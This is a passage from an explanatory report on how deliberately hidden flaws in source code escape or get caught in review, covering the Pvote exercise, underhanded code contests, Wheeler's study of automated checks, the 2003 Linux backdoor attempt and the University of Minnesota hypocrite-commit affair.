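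The result is a fairly strong argument against relying on reading alone, because the conditions for reviewing Pvote were about as favourable as a reviewer could hope for. The program was short, its author had written it to be checked, and the reviewers were skilled, suspicious and well informed. Wagner stressed in 2013 that it was not an entry in an obfuscated-code contest, because its authors had designed it to be secure and had added the flaws only afterwards. So untidy code doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the hard flaw.

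Yee and Wagner's exercise doesn't show that the code's tidiness made reviewers miss flaws. All three flaws were in the same clean program, and the reviewers found one of them easily. Yee and Wagner varied how hard the flaws were to find, not the style of the surrounding code. In Hack-a-Vote, each pair chose both what to alter and how to hide it, so the kind of flaw and its appearance varied together. Neither exercise put the same flaw into conventional and unconventional versions of the same code.

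The Pvote reviewers looked very hard at code they had orders to distrust, and still missed the hard flaw. At least for that flaw, this counts against the simplest account of how appearance works, that reviewers don't look hard at normal-looking code. A lack of time or of some particular insight is a better explanation. Appearance might have mattered in a subtler way, if a line that looked like the usual way of doing something seemed correct even on a close reading. Something similar probably happened with the unconventional averaging program from 1983. But the published passage on the Pvote search doesn't include what the reviewers thought when they read the faulty lines.

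Other checks could have made up for some of the reviewers' limits. When Wagner prepared the 2013 version, he left out the part of the supporting document that contained the original code, because anyone who compared the two versions of the code would have found the change quickly. A trusted earlier version is therefore very useful when one exists. It doesn't help with new code, and a comparison shows only what changed, not whether the change is harmful.

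The Rice researchers' preferred solution was for voting machines to print a paper record of each vote, which the voter could check and the machine could not later alter. Officials could then count the paper, so a rigged program would not decide the result even if reviewers missed the flaw. This works because a voter can easily see whether the paper shows the right candidate. Most software produces nothing that its users can check so easily.

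## Underhanded code contests and the checks that catch their entries, 2004 to 2020

Pvote's designers added flaws to a program they had written honestly. From 2004 onwards, several public contests instead asked entrants to write programs designed from the start to misbehave while looking as harmless as possible. The contest rules show what experienced programmers think a reviewer will let through. In his 2020 study, Wheeler estimated how many entries from the first contest a few simple checks would catch.

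### From vote counting to smart contracts

Daniel Horn ran the earliest underhanded code contest that Wheeler could find. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) announced it on the technology site Slashdot that October and said it was inspired by "the current E-voting scandals" and an older contest for obfuscated C programs.

Entrants in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004) had to write a program that read a string of letters, each standing for a vote, and printed totals for Bush, Kerry, Nader and everyone else. The program also had to favour a candidate, either every day or only on 2 November, the day of the US presidential election. The judges would read the programs, pick the one that looked most correct and only then run it. It would win if it miscounted; otherwise they would move on to the next. Despite its name, this was a contest for underhanded code, since a visibly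 baffling program was unlikely to look the most correct.

Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University in New York State, started the Underhanded C Contest the following year. In the contest's *FAQ*, he credits Horn's contest and recalls being impressed that even a short program for counting characters could fail on one specific day, so nobody would notice during testing. The contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, with a new task each time. The first prize was a case of beer, which the contest's *About* page calls "a huge mistake" because the original entries all came from outside the United States.

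The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons, helped design the 2015 task and put up $1,000. Disarmament inspectors need to know whether a warhead is real, but its owner doesn't want them to see the detailed radiation measurements. A program could compare the measurements with a reference and output only yes or no. Entrants had to write one that generally worked properly but returned yes for a fake under conditions the owner could arrange. More than 40 people or teams entered.

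Later contests covered other kinds of code. Wheeler lists one for cryptography, which ran from 2014 to 2018, and one for JavaScript, which drew 34 valid entries in 2015. Organisers announced a Rust contest in December 2016 and extended its deadline, but never posted any entries. Wheeler notes that it was the only contest without any entrants. The organisers did publish an article recommending fuzzing as a defence.

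The underhanded code contest that has lasted longest is for Solidity, a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Nick Johnson organised the first in 2017, and Solidity's own team revived it in 2020. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) reported 16 qualifying entries. The next contest had 18 (Solidity, 2022), but the 2024 contest had only four.

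That 2024 contest seems to be the most recent underhanded code contest. Entrants had to use a new kind of temporary storage that programmers could reach only through low-level code. The judges found only one entry worth a prize, and *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* (Mehta, 2024) includes their differing explanations. One judge took the low number of entries as a sign that Solidity had matured, another blamed the extra difficulty of low-level code, and a third wondered whether the new storage was safe or developers had censored themselves. The number of entries can't show which explanation is right. As of August 2026, the newest post on the Underhanded C Contest's site was still the 2015 results. The older contest for visibly obfuscated code is more active, and IOCCC's *Twenty Ninth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* gives plans to open the thirtieth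 towards the end of 2026.

### What the judges rewarded

Craver's contest gave more points to short, readable programs and to those whose flaw could pass as an honest error or, in the words of the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009), "a newbie coding mistake". An entry also scored higher if it still looked innocent in an editor with syntax colouring, which colours comments, numbers and other parts of the code differently. For the warhead task, the Underhanded C Contest's *This Year* (2015) promised more points for a common method of comparison, since "something weird and ad-hoc may be suspicious and hard to justify".

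The rules gave points for a common method and for short, readable code for different reasons. The points for a common method rest on something like the assumption that reviewers don't look hard at normal-looking code. The points for short, readable code were a bonus for difficulty. The 2015 rules explain that hiding a bug in such code is more impressive, and Solidity (2024) tells its entrants that a flaw is easy to hide in complex, poorly written code and harder to hide in clean code. So the organisers apparently believed both that clear code helps reviewers and that an ordinary method makes them less suspicious. These beliefs are compatible, since a project can insist on clear code because it makes flaws easier to find, without treating clarity as a sign that there are none.

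The judges' comments on entries show what they expected to make a reviewer suspicious. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, called one entry "somewhat suspicious" because it copied its data into an elaborate structure when a simple loop would have done. Patrick Collins, a judge of the 2024 Solidity contest, wrote that bizarre choices are usually the first clue to a hidden bug, although they can be hard to tell from clever ones.

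Wheeler quotes Peter Jaric, the organiser of the JavaScript contest, as saying that he found it easier to skip over code that had a good comment above it. This is only one person's admission, but Jaric noticed the effect even though he knew the code was malicious. A reviewer who reads the comment instead of the code is trusting the author's account of what the code does.

Linus Åkesson won the 2015 contest with about 60 lines of code that compared the measurements by a standard method. Two files used different sizes for the same type of number, but neither looked wrong by itself. Craver wrote that a reader who missed this mismatch would find nothing else even slightly suspicious. Chromium OS reviewers also did badly on flaws that they could recognise only by understanding more of the system, so this kind of flaw may be hard to find whether or not the code is tidy.

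Deniability helps less than the other qualities in getting a flaw past a reviewer. It matters more after someone finds the flaw, because an author who can pass it off as a mistake can apologise, fix it and go on contributing. Rewarding deniability makes sense if the judges thought that reviewers usually assume a flaw is a mistake, as is reasonable in most projects.

The contests didn't test these well-informed opinions on reviewers. Judges knew that entrants were trying to deceive them, and they were looking for the cleverest program rather than recording how often a flaw escaped notice. In 2015, entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without help. If the judges had noted which flaws they found before opening that file, they would have had a rough detection rate, but the published results don't include one.

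The entries are also an unusual sample of underhanded code, because contestants had up to three months to polish a short program and were competing on ingenuity. A real saboteur might write something much cruder, or might have a larger budget and a larger program to hide things in.

The contests never tried a better test that would have been easy to arrange. A reader suggested it in a comment on *Underhanded C Contest* (Schneier, 2005), the security blog post that announced the first C contest. It was the converse of the contest: students would receive five programs, be told that at least one was malicious, and try to find the bad code. If some of the five had been harmless, the test would also have measured false alarms.

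### Five checks on 40 entries

Wheeler studied the programs rather than the reviewers. He chose Horn's contest because it was the earliest. He excluded one published entry that contained no attack, leaving 40 programs in C or C++. For each one, he identified the lines that caused the miscount, then considered whether any of five checks would expose them.

Several of the checks involve the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The counts below are totals of the entry-by-entry results in Wheeler's appendix.

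| Check | How it works | Entries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | The compiler gcc points out code that is legal but often wrong, such as one equals sign where a comparison needs two | 15 |
| Limits on macros | A macro makes the compiler replace one piece of text with another before translating the program. The rule allows macros only where nothing else will do, requires capital letters for their names, and has several people review each one | 9 |
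| No lookalike names | A tool rejects names that a reader could confuse with numbers or other names, such as a lower-case L that looks like the digit 1 | 8 |
| Address sanitizer | Extra code watches the program as it runs and reports any use of memory outside the permitted areas | 5 |
| Clear comments | Editors colour the comments, and a formatting tool stops any working code from following a comment on the same line | 2 |

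Together, the checks caught 30 of the 40 entries (75%), nine of them twice. They missed Kristian Nielsen's entry, whose indentation made a line seem to run when it didn't. Apple's certificate flaw also involved misleading indentation. Wheeler had switched on gcc's warning for this, but a defect in gcc stopped it from working, and he reported the defect to its developer. With a working warning, the total would have been 31. A project that depends on a warning should keep a few examples of bad code and check regularly that they still trigger it.

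Wheeler judged that six of the other nine would make a human reviewer suspicious, for instance because their code was highly nonstandard or unusually repetitive. The remaining three entries, or 7.5%, passed the checks and didn't look suspicious.

In his appendix, Wheeler also marked 15 of the 40 entries as suspicious-looking and 25 as not. The checks caught 9 of the 15 suspicious-looking entries and 21 of the other 25. With so few entries the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the checks did worse on innocent-looking code. That is their main attraction, since a compiler applies the same rules to a line whether or not the code around it is tidy.

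The checks also caught both of the contest's winners, by Paul Parkanzky and Michal Zalewski, which had scored 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10. The three entries that escaped had scored lower, at 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7, so what is hard for human judges to spot evidently differs from what is hard for compilers to detect.

Forced reformatting, part of the check on comments, deserves more attention than its two catches suggest. When a tool formats everyone's code the same way, a neat layout is no longer a reason to trust the author. Wheeler cites a 2013 survey in which 70% of code in the language Go already had the format that Go's standard tool produces. Such tools have bugs, so he suggests compiling the program before and after reformatting to confirm that its meaning hasn't changed. Reformatting doesn't change the names, the comments or the choice of method, all of which can still make harmful code look ordinary.

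Wheeler trusted syntax colouring much less. He opened a Python program that he knew relied on a misleading comment and still didn't notice the differences in colour.

### The same condition twice

One of the three entries that escaped was by Jared Sohn. Its flaw is a single wrong letter, in the line that decides whether a vote is for Nader. The line should accept either a small n or a capital N, but it reads:

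`((Vote == 'n') || (Vote == 'n'))`

The two vertical bars mean "or". In Horn's contest, a vote for Nader was a capital N, which C treats as a different character from a small n. The program tests whether the vote is a small n, then runs the same test again. Both tests are false for a capital N, so the program adds the vote to the total for other candidates. The overall number of votes is still right, so nothing looks wrong unless someone knows how many Nader should have had.

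A reader could complete this line from habit, as most participants in the 1983 experiment probably did. Programmers often test for both forms of a letter, and a reader who expects the pair may see it even though it isn't there.

A compiler warning about repeated conditions would expose the flaw. If both sides of an "or" are identical, the second can never change the answer, so it is either useless or a mistake. Wheeler got no such warning from gcc on this line, even with many warnings switched on. He thought one might be fairly easy to add, because compilers already search for repeated expressions to make programs run faster. Programmers rarely have a good reason to test the same thing twice in a row, so the warning should produce few false alarms, and it would also catch typos. He proposed similar warnings for the other two entries that escaped, one that prepared only part of a table before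 using it and one that treated one type of number as another.

### How far to trust the 75%

Wheeler chose the five checks after studying the entries. He acknowledged that some might call this unfair, but said he only wanted to show that a small set of simple, general checks can often detect underhanded code. The study does show that, but the 75% measures how well the checks fit this collection, and the figure would probably be lower for another. To find out, someone would have to settle on a list of checks before applying it to the entries from another contest.

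Wheeler also never ran most of the checks on the whole collection. He ran gcc on every entry, and its warnings caught 15 of the 40, or 37.5%. He didn't have time to run the address sanitizer on all of them, and he predicted what a tool for detecting lookalike names would find instead of building one. The limits on macros depend partly on human reviewers. His predictions are probably mostly right, because it's usually clear whether a program breaks a simple rule, but half of the 30 catches depend on them.

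The figure of 7.5% is weaker still, because it also depends on Wheeler's opinion of what looks suspicious. He was an experienced reader who already knew that each program was malicious. An ordinary reviewer in a hurry might well have accepted some of the six entries he flagged as suspicious. If reviewers had accepted all six, nine entries would have got through, or ten with the faulty version of gcc. Two of the 40 programs were Wheeler's own. The compiler warnings caught one, and he judged the other suspicious.

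Even with an explanation in front of him, Wheeler sometimes found it hard to locate the harmful lines. In four cases, that was partly because the organisers' explanation was wrong or incomplete. One explanation attributed a miscount to a swapped letter O and zero, but the cause was arithmetic elsewhere in the program. Another left out the compiler instruction that caused the harm, without which the code was fine. A third described an attack that wasn't in the published program, so Wheeler excluded that program. The organisers knew the entries were meant to deceive them, yet they misdescribed about a tenth of the programs. This shows that noticing something wrong is easier than understanding it, though the figure isn't a detection rate.

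The study doesn't measure false alarms either. Many entries contained unrelated slips that gcc correctly reported, and Wheeler didn't count those reports as catches, because an author could fix the slips and leave the attack in place. A reviewer would still have had to read the reports. He also cites Les Hatton, who found in 2005 that MISRA C, a set of rules for using C in critical systems, had an "unacceptably low" ratio of real to false alarms on a body of real code. Developers who see too many pointless warnings tend to stop reading them.

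Horn's entrants also had little reason to avoid warnings, since the judges would inspect the code by eye. They wrote for versions of gcc that were current in 2004, and Wheeler used a much later one. A present-day saboteur could run the same public tools before submitting anything. Wheeler answers that a project can announce that it uses extra checks and keep the details of a few of them private. He also argues that checks needn't be perfect. A saboteur has to write code that does one particular wrong thing while appearing correct, and every additional check makes that harder and raises the risk of exposure. This seems right, though the checks work best against someone who has a lot to lose by being caught.

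The study is too pessimistic in one respect, because its five checks didn't include ordinary testing. Of the 40 programs, 31 could miscount on any day of the year, and Wheeler thought that good tests could expose all of them. A single vote for Nader would have revealed Sohn's flaw. The three entries that escaped were all among these 31, and so was Nielsen's. The other nine programs could miscount only on election day, so tests on an earlier date could miss them, but the five checks caught seven of those and Wheeler found the other two suspicious. By his judgements, adding good tests to the five checks would have left every entry either caught or suspicious. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small program whose correct output everyone knows, and larger programs are much harder to test so thoroughly.

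Wheeler noticed that the attacks became easier to find as he reviewed more entries, and suggested training reviewers on examples. He had worked through the entries roughly from hardest to easiest, which could explain the improvement by itself. Still, training would be easy to try, and an experiment could control for this by using programs in random order.

### Changes to languages and the need for specialists

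Many of the entries Wheeler collected exploited common mistakes, as did a 2003 attempt to tamper with Linux, so warnings designed to catch honest mistakes can also catch some sabotage. Such warnings can be worth using even if no one ever tries to sabotage the project.

The developers of a language can go further and change the language or its tools. Many entries in the 2017 Solidity contest gave the name of a built-in feature a new meaning, so a reader could mistake it for the built-in. Christian Reitwiessner, writing for Solidity's developers, said that they had added warnings about this shortly before the contest began and were still working to complete them. Wheeler fairly credits the contest with leading to changes in Solidity, but the developers had evidently anticipated this particular problem. Another common approach was to send money to a contract in a way that bypassed its internal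 accounting, which Reitwiessner called "quite tricky" to solve by changing the language. The developers could still document what reviewers should look for when they couldn't prevent an attack.

In the cryptography contest, by contrast, many winners exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptography, so the code could correctly implement a subtly flawed method. Compilers can't detect such a flaw, and neither can reviewers who know only the programming language. Wheeler concluded that specialists must review such code in depth. He thought the simple checks would still help them, because reviewers who don't have to hunt for swapped characters have more time to work out what the software does.

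## The Linux kernel: the 2003 attempt and the hypocrite commits of 2020 and 2021

In 2003, an intruder added a backdoor to a copy of the Linux kernel's source code. In 2020, two university researchers sent kernel developers deliberately faulty patches to see whether anyone would notice.

### A change with no record of approval

In 2003, kernel developers kept their main copy of the source code in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked it, so the project kept a second copy in another system, CVS. On 5 November, Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no link to an approval record. Princeton CITP's blog post *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that nobody had approved the change and that it wasn't in BitKeeper. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack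 Attempt Discovered* (2003), the change falsely carried the name of David Miller, a long-time kernel developer.

The intruder had added two lines to a function that lets a program wait for something to happen. They looked like a check on an unusual combination of options, but one condition read `current->uid = 0`, with one equals sign rather than two. The single equals sign gave the program the powers of user 0, the account with full control of the computer, instead of checking whether that user was running it.

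McVoy didn't see this at first. Another developer asked out of curiosity which lines had changed, and McVoy posted them to the kernel mailing list (McVoy, 2003, *BK2CVS problem*). Ten minutes later someone replied that they looked odd. Fifteen minutes after that, Chad Kitching pointed out that the code set the user number to zero and asked whether this was an attempted backdoor. McVoy answered, "Good eyes, I missed that" (quoted in Ladd, 2003, *Re: BK2CVS problem*).

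Once several people had the two suspicious lines in front of them, they quickly found the problem by reading, but they were looking at those lines only because a record was missing. Checking records doesn't require understanding the code, so it didn't matter that the lines looked ordinary or carried a trusted name. Readers had also had little time to find the change on their own, since it had been in the CVS copy for only about a day. It never reached the main copy, and Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, notes that no release contained it.

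Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, thought the 2003 attempt was a good example of what examiners of voting software would have to catch (*Thwarted Linux backdoor*). But an examiner who receives only a finished program, as the Hack-a-Vote auditors did, has no record of approvals to check and has to rely on reading the code.

Records of origin expose changes that bypass the approval process, but not harmful changes that go through it. A contributor who has earned the right to approve changes, as in the later xz utils backdoor, can leave records that look in order. The records also produce false alarms. In 2025, Linus Torvalds noticed that many commits in a request from Kees Cook, a well-known kernel security developer, had been altered in strange ways. Corbet (2025), in *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions*, reports that Cook temporarily lost access to his kernel.org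 account before the cause turned out to be an innocent mistake with Git, the system that replaced BitKeeper.

### The University of Minnesota patches

The Minnesota patches went through the normal submission process, so only reviewers could stop them. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu belonged to a security research group that had contributed roughly 400 bug fixes to the kernel since 2018. In August 2020, they began sending what they called "hypocrite commits", small patches that each fixed a real but minor bug and deliberately introduced another flaw. They used two Gmail accounts under the false names James Bond and George Acosta, so reviewers had no reason to connect the patches with the university.

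In November 2020, a leading security conference run by the engineering association IEEE accepted their paper, and Lu posted its abstract on Twitter. The next day, Sarah Jamie Lewis, who ran a privacy research organisation, publicly questioned the ethics of the work. On 1 December, she and three others wrote to the conference's chairs. In their letter (Linderud and Torres-Arias, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*), they objected that the researchers had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of ethics approval, and that already overburdened kernel developers couldn't tell which patches were malicious. They also stated that the experiment had put exploitable code into the kernel, but this later turned out to be wrong.

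Wu and Lu (2020) responded on 15 December with *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. They wrote that no faulty patch had got further than email, and they apologised for taking up maintainers' time. By then the university's ethics board had exempted the study from review, but only after the experiment was over.

The dispute went quiet until April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, a doctoral student in the same group, sent a new batch of small patches. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reports that one developer questioned one of the patches the next day and a second developer rejected it the day after. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, told Pakki to stop submitting "known-invalid patches" and accused the group of experimenting on reviewers again. Pakki answered that the patches came from a new static analysis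 tool whose "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him and asked other maintainers to reject anything from the university's email addresses by default. He also prepared to remove 190 of its earlier commits, with another 68 set aside for closer inspection.

Two days later, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers who advise the nonprofit behind Linux, was more cautious. *A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021) quotes its initial judgement that "the vast majority of patches have been in good faith". On 23 April, the Foundation asked the university to identify every deliberately faulty patch, withdraw the paper and make sure that future experiments on people had proper review and, normally, consent.

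Lu, Wu and Pakki apologised the next day in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They admitted that they should have consulted the community, but insisted that the 190 older patches and the April ones were unrelated to the experiment. Kroah-Hartman rejected the apology and referred them to the Foundation's letter, according to Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* (2021). The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April. Kroah-Hartman writes in his slides *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025) that they did so hours before IEEE would have revoked it. On 27 April, the researchers published details of the patches, with the consent of the developers who had replied to them.

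### What happened to each patch

On 5 May, the Board published its full account, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021). The report traces five patches, using the researchers' own numbering. Wu and Lu sent patch 5 first, followed by patches 2, 1, 3 and 4.

| Patch | Was it faulty? | Accepted? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, although the researchers meant it to be | Yes | A maintainer reviewed and accepted it. Developers removed it in 2021 because of the false name |
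| 2 | Yes | No | It copied an earlier bad patch, and maintainers quickly recognised it as invalid |
| 3 | Yes | No | A reviewer replied within five hours that it was wrong and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored |
| 4 | Yes | No | The maintainer replied after six days that it was wrong and suggested another approach. The sender apologised |
| 5 | Incomplete, but meant as a genuine fix | No | The maintainer ignored it because developers already knew the name was false |

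Patch 1 added a single error message. Its author had misunderstood how the kernel handles a common type of device connection, so the patch didn't contain the intended flaw. After the maintainer accepted it, the sender asked whether the change was really all right and was told that it was. Removing the patch in 2021 didn't fix anything. Kroah-Hartman (2021) wrote in the removal message that the original change was "of useless consequence", and that the kernel could not knowingly accept anonymous contributions.

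Patch 5 wasn't part of the experiment. The researchers explained that they had already set up a computer to use the false name and then sent an ordinary fix from it by mistake. The Board found this plausible, because someone in the group had earlier tried to make a similar fix under a real name.

That leaves three patches that were meant to be faulty and were, and reviewers rejected all three. The Board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended". Its members were judging a process they helped to run, but the email threads are public, and the University of Minnesota accepted the findings in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The university added only that a visiting student had sent four more patches from a private address, and that developers had accepted none of them. Its statement also says that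 all four patches in the experiment stopped at the review stage, but patch 1 entered the kernel's repository.

Wu and Lu's earlier account suggests a different reason why the faulty patches stayed out of the kernel. They described a procedure in which, as soon as a maintainer replied "looks good", they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. In all three cases, they wrote, maintainers confirmed that they would not go ahead. This implies that the researchers' warnings stopped the patches, whereas the Board reported that reviewers had refused them. The difference matters because approval by the reviewers would have been evidence that review had failed. The Board's version is better supported because it dates each first reply and describes the objections that followed.

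But a reviewer may reject a patch without noticing the planted flaw. destinyland's Slashdot post *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes at length from Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021). In the extract, Corbet agrees that maintainers accepted none of the three faulty patches, but adds that "the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question".

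One reviewer gave an example in the comments on Corbet's *Looking back at the UMN episode* (2021). The researchers had told him that he caught some bugs in their patch but missed the one they planted, a use of memory after the program had released it. He replied that this was not a bug, because another part of the program kept the memory in use, but the researchers still disagreed. If he was right, they had failed to plant that flaw, as they had with patch 1. Otherwise, he had rejected a harmful patch without noticing its most harmful flaw.

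In either case the project was safe, and maintainers have good reason to be satisfied. But a reviewer can reject a careless patch without finding everything wrong with it, so the result is weaker evidence about a careful saboteur, whose patch might have no fault except the hidden one. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer on the Board, made a similar point at a maintainers' meeting in September 2021. He said that the Minnesota researchers "weren't smart" about how they tried to add bugs, and asked what would happen if someone smarter tried. Kroah-Hartman wrote "Our development model works!" in his slides, and then added "We got lucky".

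Three patches is also a very small sample. If reviewers had only an even chance of refusing each one, they would still refuse all three one time in eight. The experiment had only one harmless patch for comparison, and that one was accidental, so it gives no useful false-alarm rate.

Wu and Lu's faulty patches each changed fewer than five lines and appeared to fix minor bugs, yet reviewers examined them closely enough to object. This suggests that small patches with an ordinary purpose get more than minimal scrutiny. However, reviewers may have been more careful because they didn't know the senders. Nobody sent the same patches under a trusted name or in a less conventional form, so the effects of trust and appearance are unknown.

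### Reading 435 commits again

The earlier patches from the university are in some ways more informative than the experiment, because there were so many of them. The Board and other developers re-examined 435 commits, including some that group members had sent from other addresses:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or removed by others | 25 |
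| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 commits in need of fixing include patch 1, although the Board described it as valid. Excluding that patch, 64 of the 435 commits (15%) were faulty. Kroah-Hartman gives about 20% in his slides, apparently because he counted every commit outside the "correct" row, including old commits with no known fault.

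Reviewers had accepted all 64 faulty patches, and the university says the group sent them in good faith. Other developers or the author had already dealt with 26 of them. The other 38 stayed in the kernel until the re-review, probably for a year or more in most cases. This shows that small, plausible fixes can be wrong and still pass review when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the group's faulty patches that reviewers rejected.

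Kroah-Hartman noted that almost all of the university's changes were to the "cleanup paths" of obscure drivers. A driver is the part of the kernel that operates a particular device, and its cleanup code runs only when something has gone wrong. Few people know such code well. A shortage of time and expertise could therefore explain most of the missed mistakes, even if the code's conventional look had no effect. Trust may have contributed too. Edge suggested that a maintainer might look less closely at a simple-looking fix from a university address, though the re-review didn't test this.

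Kroah-Hartman called the overall quality of the university's patches very poor. That seems a little harsh given his own figures for the whole kernel. In 2021, developers marked 13,587 of 79,662 commits, or 17%, as fixes for earlier ones. This isn't a true error rate, since one faulty commit can need several fixes and many faults remain undiscovered, but other contributors evidently make mistakes often too. However, a patch of a few lines meant only to fix a bug should go wrong less often than a large new feature.

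The experiment was supposed to take maintainers a few minutes, but the re-review took a lot of work. Kroah-Hartman credited 95 developers in his slides, while David Wheeler, who conducted the study of underhanded code, counted 85 whom the Board had thanked. Kroah-Hartman had called his first 190 removals "easy", but developers still had to inspect them by hand, because removing a correct fix would bring back the bug. By 29 April, Corbet counted 42 patches still due for removal. Kroah-Hartman posted the last removals on 3 May, along with correct replacements. The repairs reached the main kernel on 20 May and the older supported versions by 3 June. The re-review also got 38 honest mistakes fixed.

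### Why honest mistakes looked like sabotage

Pakki's patches of April 2021 resembled the hypocrite commits in that they were small, came from the same research group and supposedly fixed problems that few people would ever run into. It's FOSS's *Here's Why University of Minnesota is Getting Banned From Contributing to Linux* describes one that a couple of developers initially approved because it was simple and seemed to improve the code. The experienced kernel developer Al Viro then objected that it was a "fix that does not fix anything". The patch seems to have been useless rather than dangerous, but it is a small real example of a tidy change with an ordinary purpose getting approval too easily.

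A saboteur might send such a patch, but so might an inexperienced researcher who trusts a new tool's output, and a reviewer can't tell which from the text of the patch. In a comment on Edge's article, a developer using the name wtarreau wrote that the university's patches were all presented as fixes for a potential problem, with a good justification. To find out whether the problem was real, a reviewer would have to repeat the analysis that the author was supposed to have done. If everyone had to do that for every patch, he argued, development would have come to a halt long ago.

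Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was mistaken, though understandable, since the group had deceived reviewers before and was sending bad patches again. The university and the Board, in its first statement, both said the recent patches were sent in good faith. None of the 435 commits contained a deliberate flaw, and the only one from the experiment, patch 1, was harmless. Even at this university, 64 accepted patches contained honest mistakes, compared with three patches that were deliberately faulty. A bad patch alone is weak evidence of sabotage when mistakes are this common.

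Some kernel developers thought the project had treated the group unfairly. The day after the Board's report came out, the kernel developer Machek (2021) replied that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked, "Do we owe them apology, too?" Yet as late as 29 April, Kroah-Hartman had described commits from the university's addresses as submitted in "bad faith". Machek later quoted Cook conceding that the wording was "sub-optimal" because it could have separated malicious changes more clearly from valid fixes. When the university confirmed the Board's findings, Cook (2021) thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes. Kroah-Hartman apologised that September for yelling at the researchers.

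The ban would have been a poor defence against a similar experiment, because it covered the university's addresses and the hypocrite commits had come from Gmail. It did put pressure on the university and give developers time to check the older commits. But suspicion also harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, told Lu that the episode had made him "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people I don't know".

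At the September meeting, several developers argued for putting more effort into finding bugs of every kind. Kroah-Hartman said he had probably written more security bugs than anyone else, and Cook agreed that the number of bugs a person creates depends almost entirely on how much code they write. Better tools can find bugs without anyone guessing the author's motives.

### The dispute over consent

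Wu and Lu wrote in their apology that they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the experiment "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". That would probably have changed the result, given how much a security instruction helped the reviewers tested by Braz and colleagues.

The researchers had also argued in their *Clarifications* that the study was not human-subjects research, because it examined a process and collected no personal data. They admitted there that they should have let the ethics board decide this before they began. After the paper had been withdrawn, the university still maintained that the study wasn't human-subjects research. In the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, Ts'o speculated that the university had a financial reason to say so, since it might otherwise have had to return the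 government grant that paid for the work.

René Mayrhofer, who had signed the December letter, answered the main argument in the same discussion. He wrote that an experiment can harm people without injuring them, and that wasting their time is a harm. Researchers may sometimes deceive people when asking for consent would defeat an important purpose, but only under close independent oversight, and they can't decide for themselves that their safeguards are good enough. Wheeler pointed to the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of US rules on research with human subjects, which treats informed consent as essential. The Menlo Report of 2012 applies the same principles to computer security research. IEEE also concluded that the paper had violated its ethical guidelines.

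As an example of the harm, the Board described how the reviewer of patch 3 had taken the sender for a beginner and spent time teaching them how to correct the mistake. The sender already knew that the patch was bad. Reviewers' time is the kernel project's scarcest resource, and people who volunteer to teach beginners may become less willing if some of them turn out to be pretending.

A commenter called epa thought the critics were exaggerating. Some had invoked the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical experiments written after the Second World War, and epa considered it absurd to do so over a few bad patches. Employers often send staff fake phishing emails without asking each person first, epa argued, and a real attacker wouldn't ask for consent either and might never be found out. Another commenter replied that somebody senior authorises a phishing test, and that employees have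 usually agreed to monitoring as a condition of their job.

The objection to the Nuremberg comparison seems fair, but it doesn't justify this experiment. The phishing comparison mostly supports the critics, since nobody with authority over the kernel had approved the test. It does suggest a better design, in which a few senior maintainers agree in advance and make sure no faulty patch gets merged. It is less clear whether they could consent for the other reviewers, many of whom work for other companies or volunteer. Reviewers could instead agree to occasional tests without knowing when they would happen. This might make them slightly more alert, but the effect would probably fade over several months.

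Under the kernel's current guidelines, as summarised in Kroah-Hartman's slides, researchers may study public data freely but may experiment on developers' behaviour only with people who have opted in. Researchers who send patches must also explain how they found the problem, how it could occur on a running system, why the change is correct and how they tested it. This moves some of the work of checking back to the author. A dishonest author can invent the answers, but has to make more claims that a reviewer can check.

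In November 2021, according to the slides, a professor at the university asked whether the group could start sending patches again, and Kroah-Hartman and Cook refused. Patches arrived in December anyway, and by January developers had noticed that they were incorrect. In February, the university admitted that it had never provided the training it had promised. In April 2022, it brought in a kernel developer to help.

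## The xz utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

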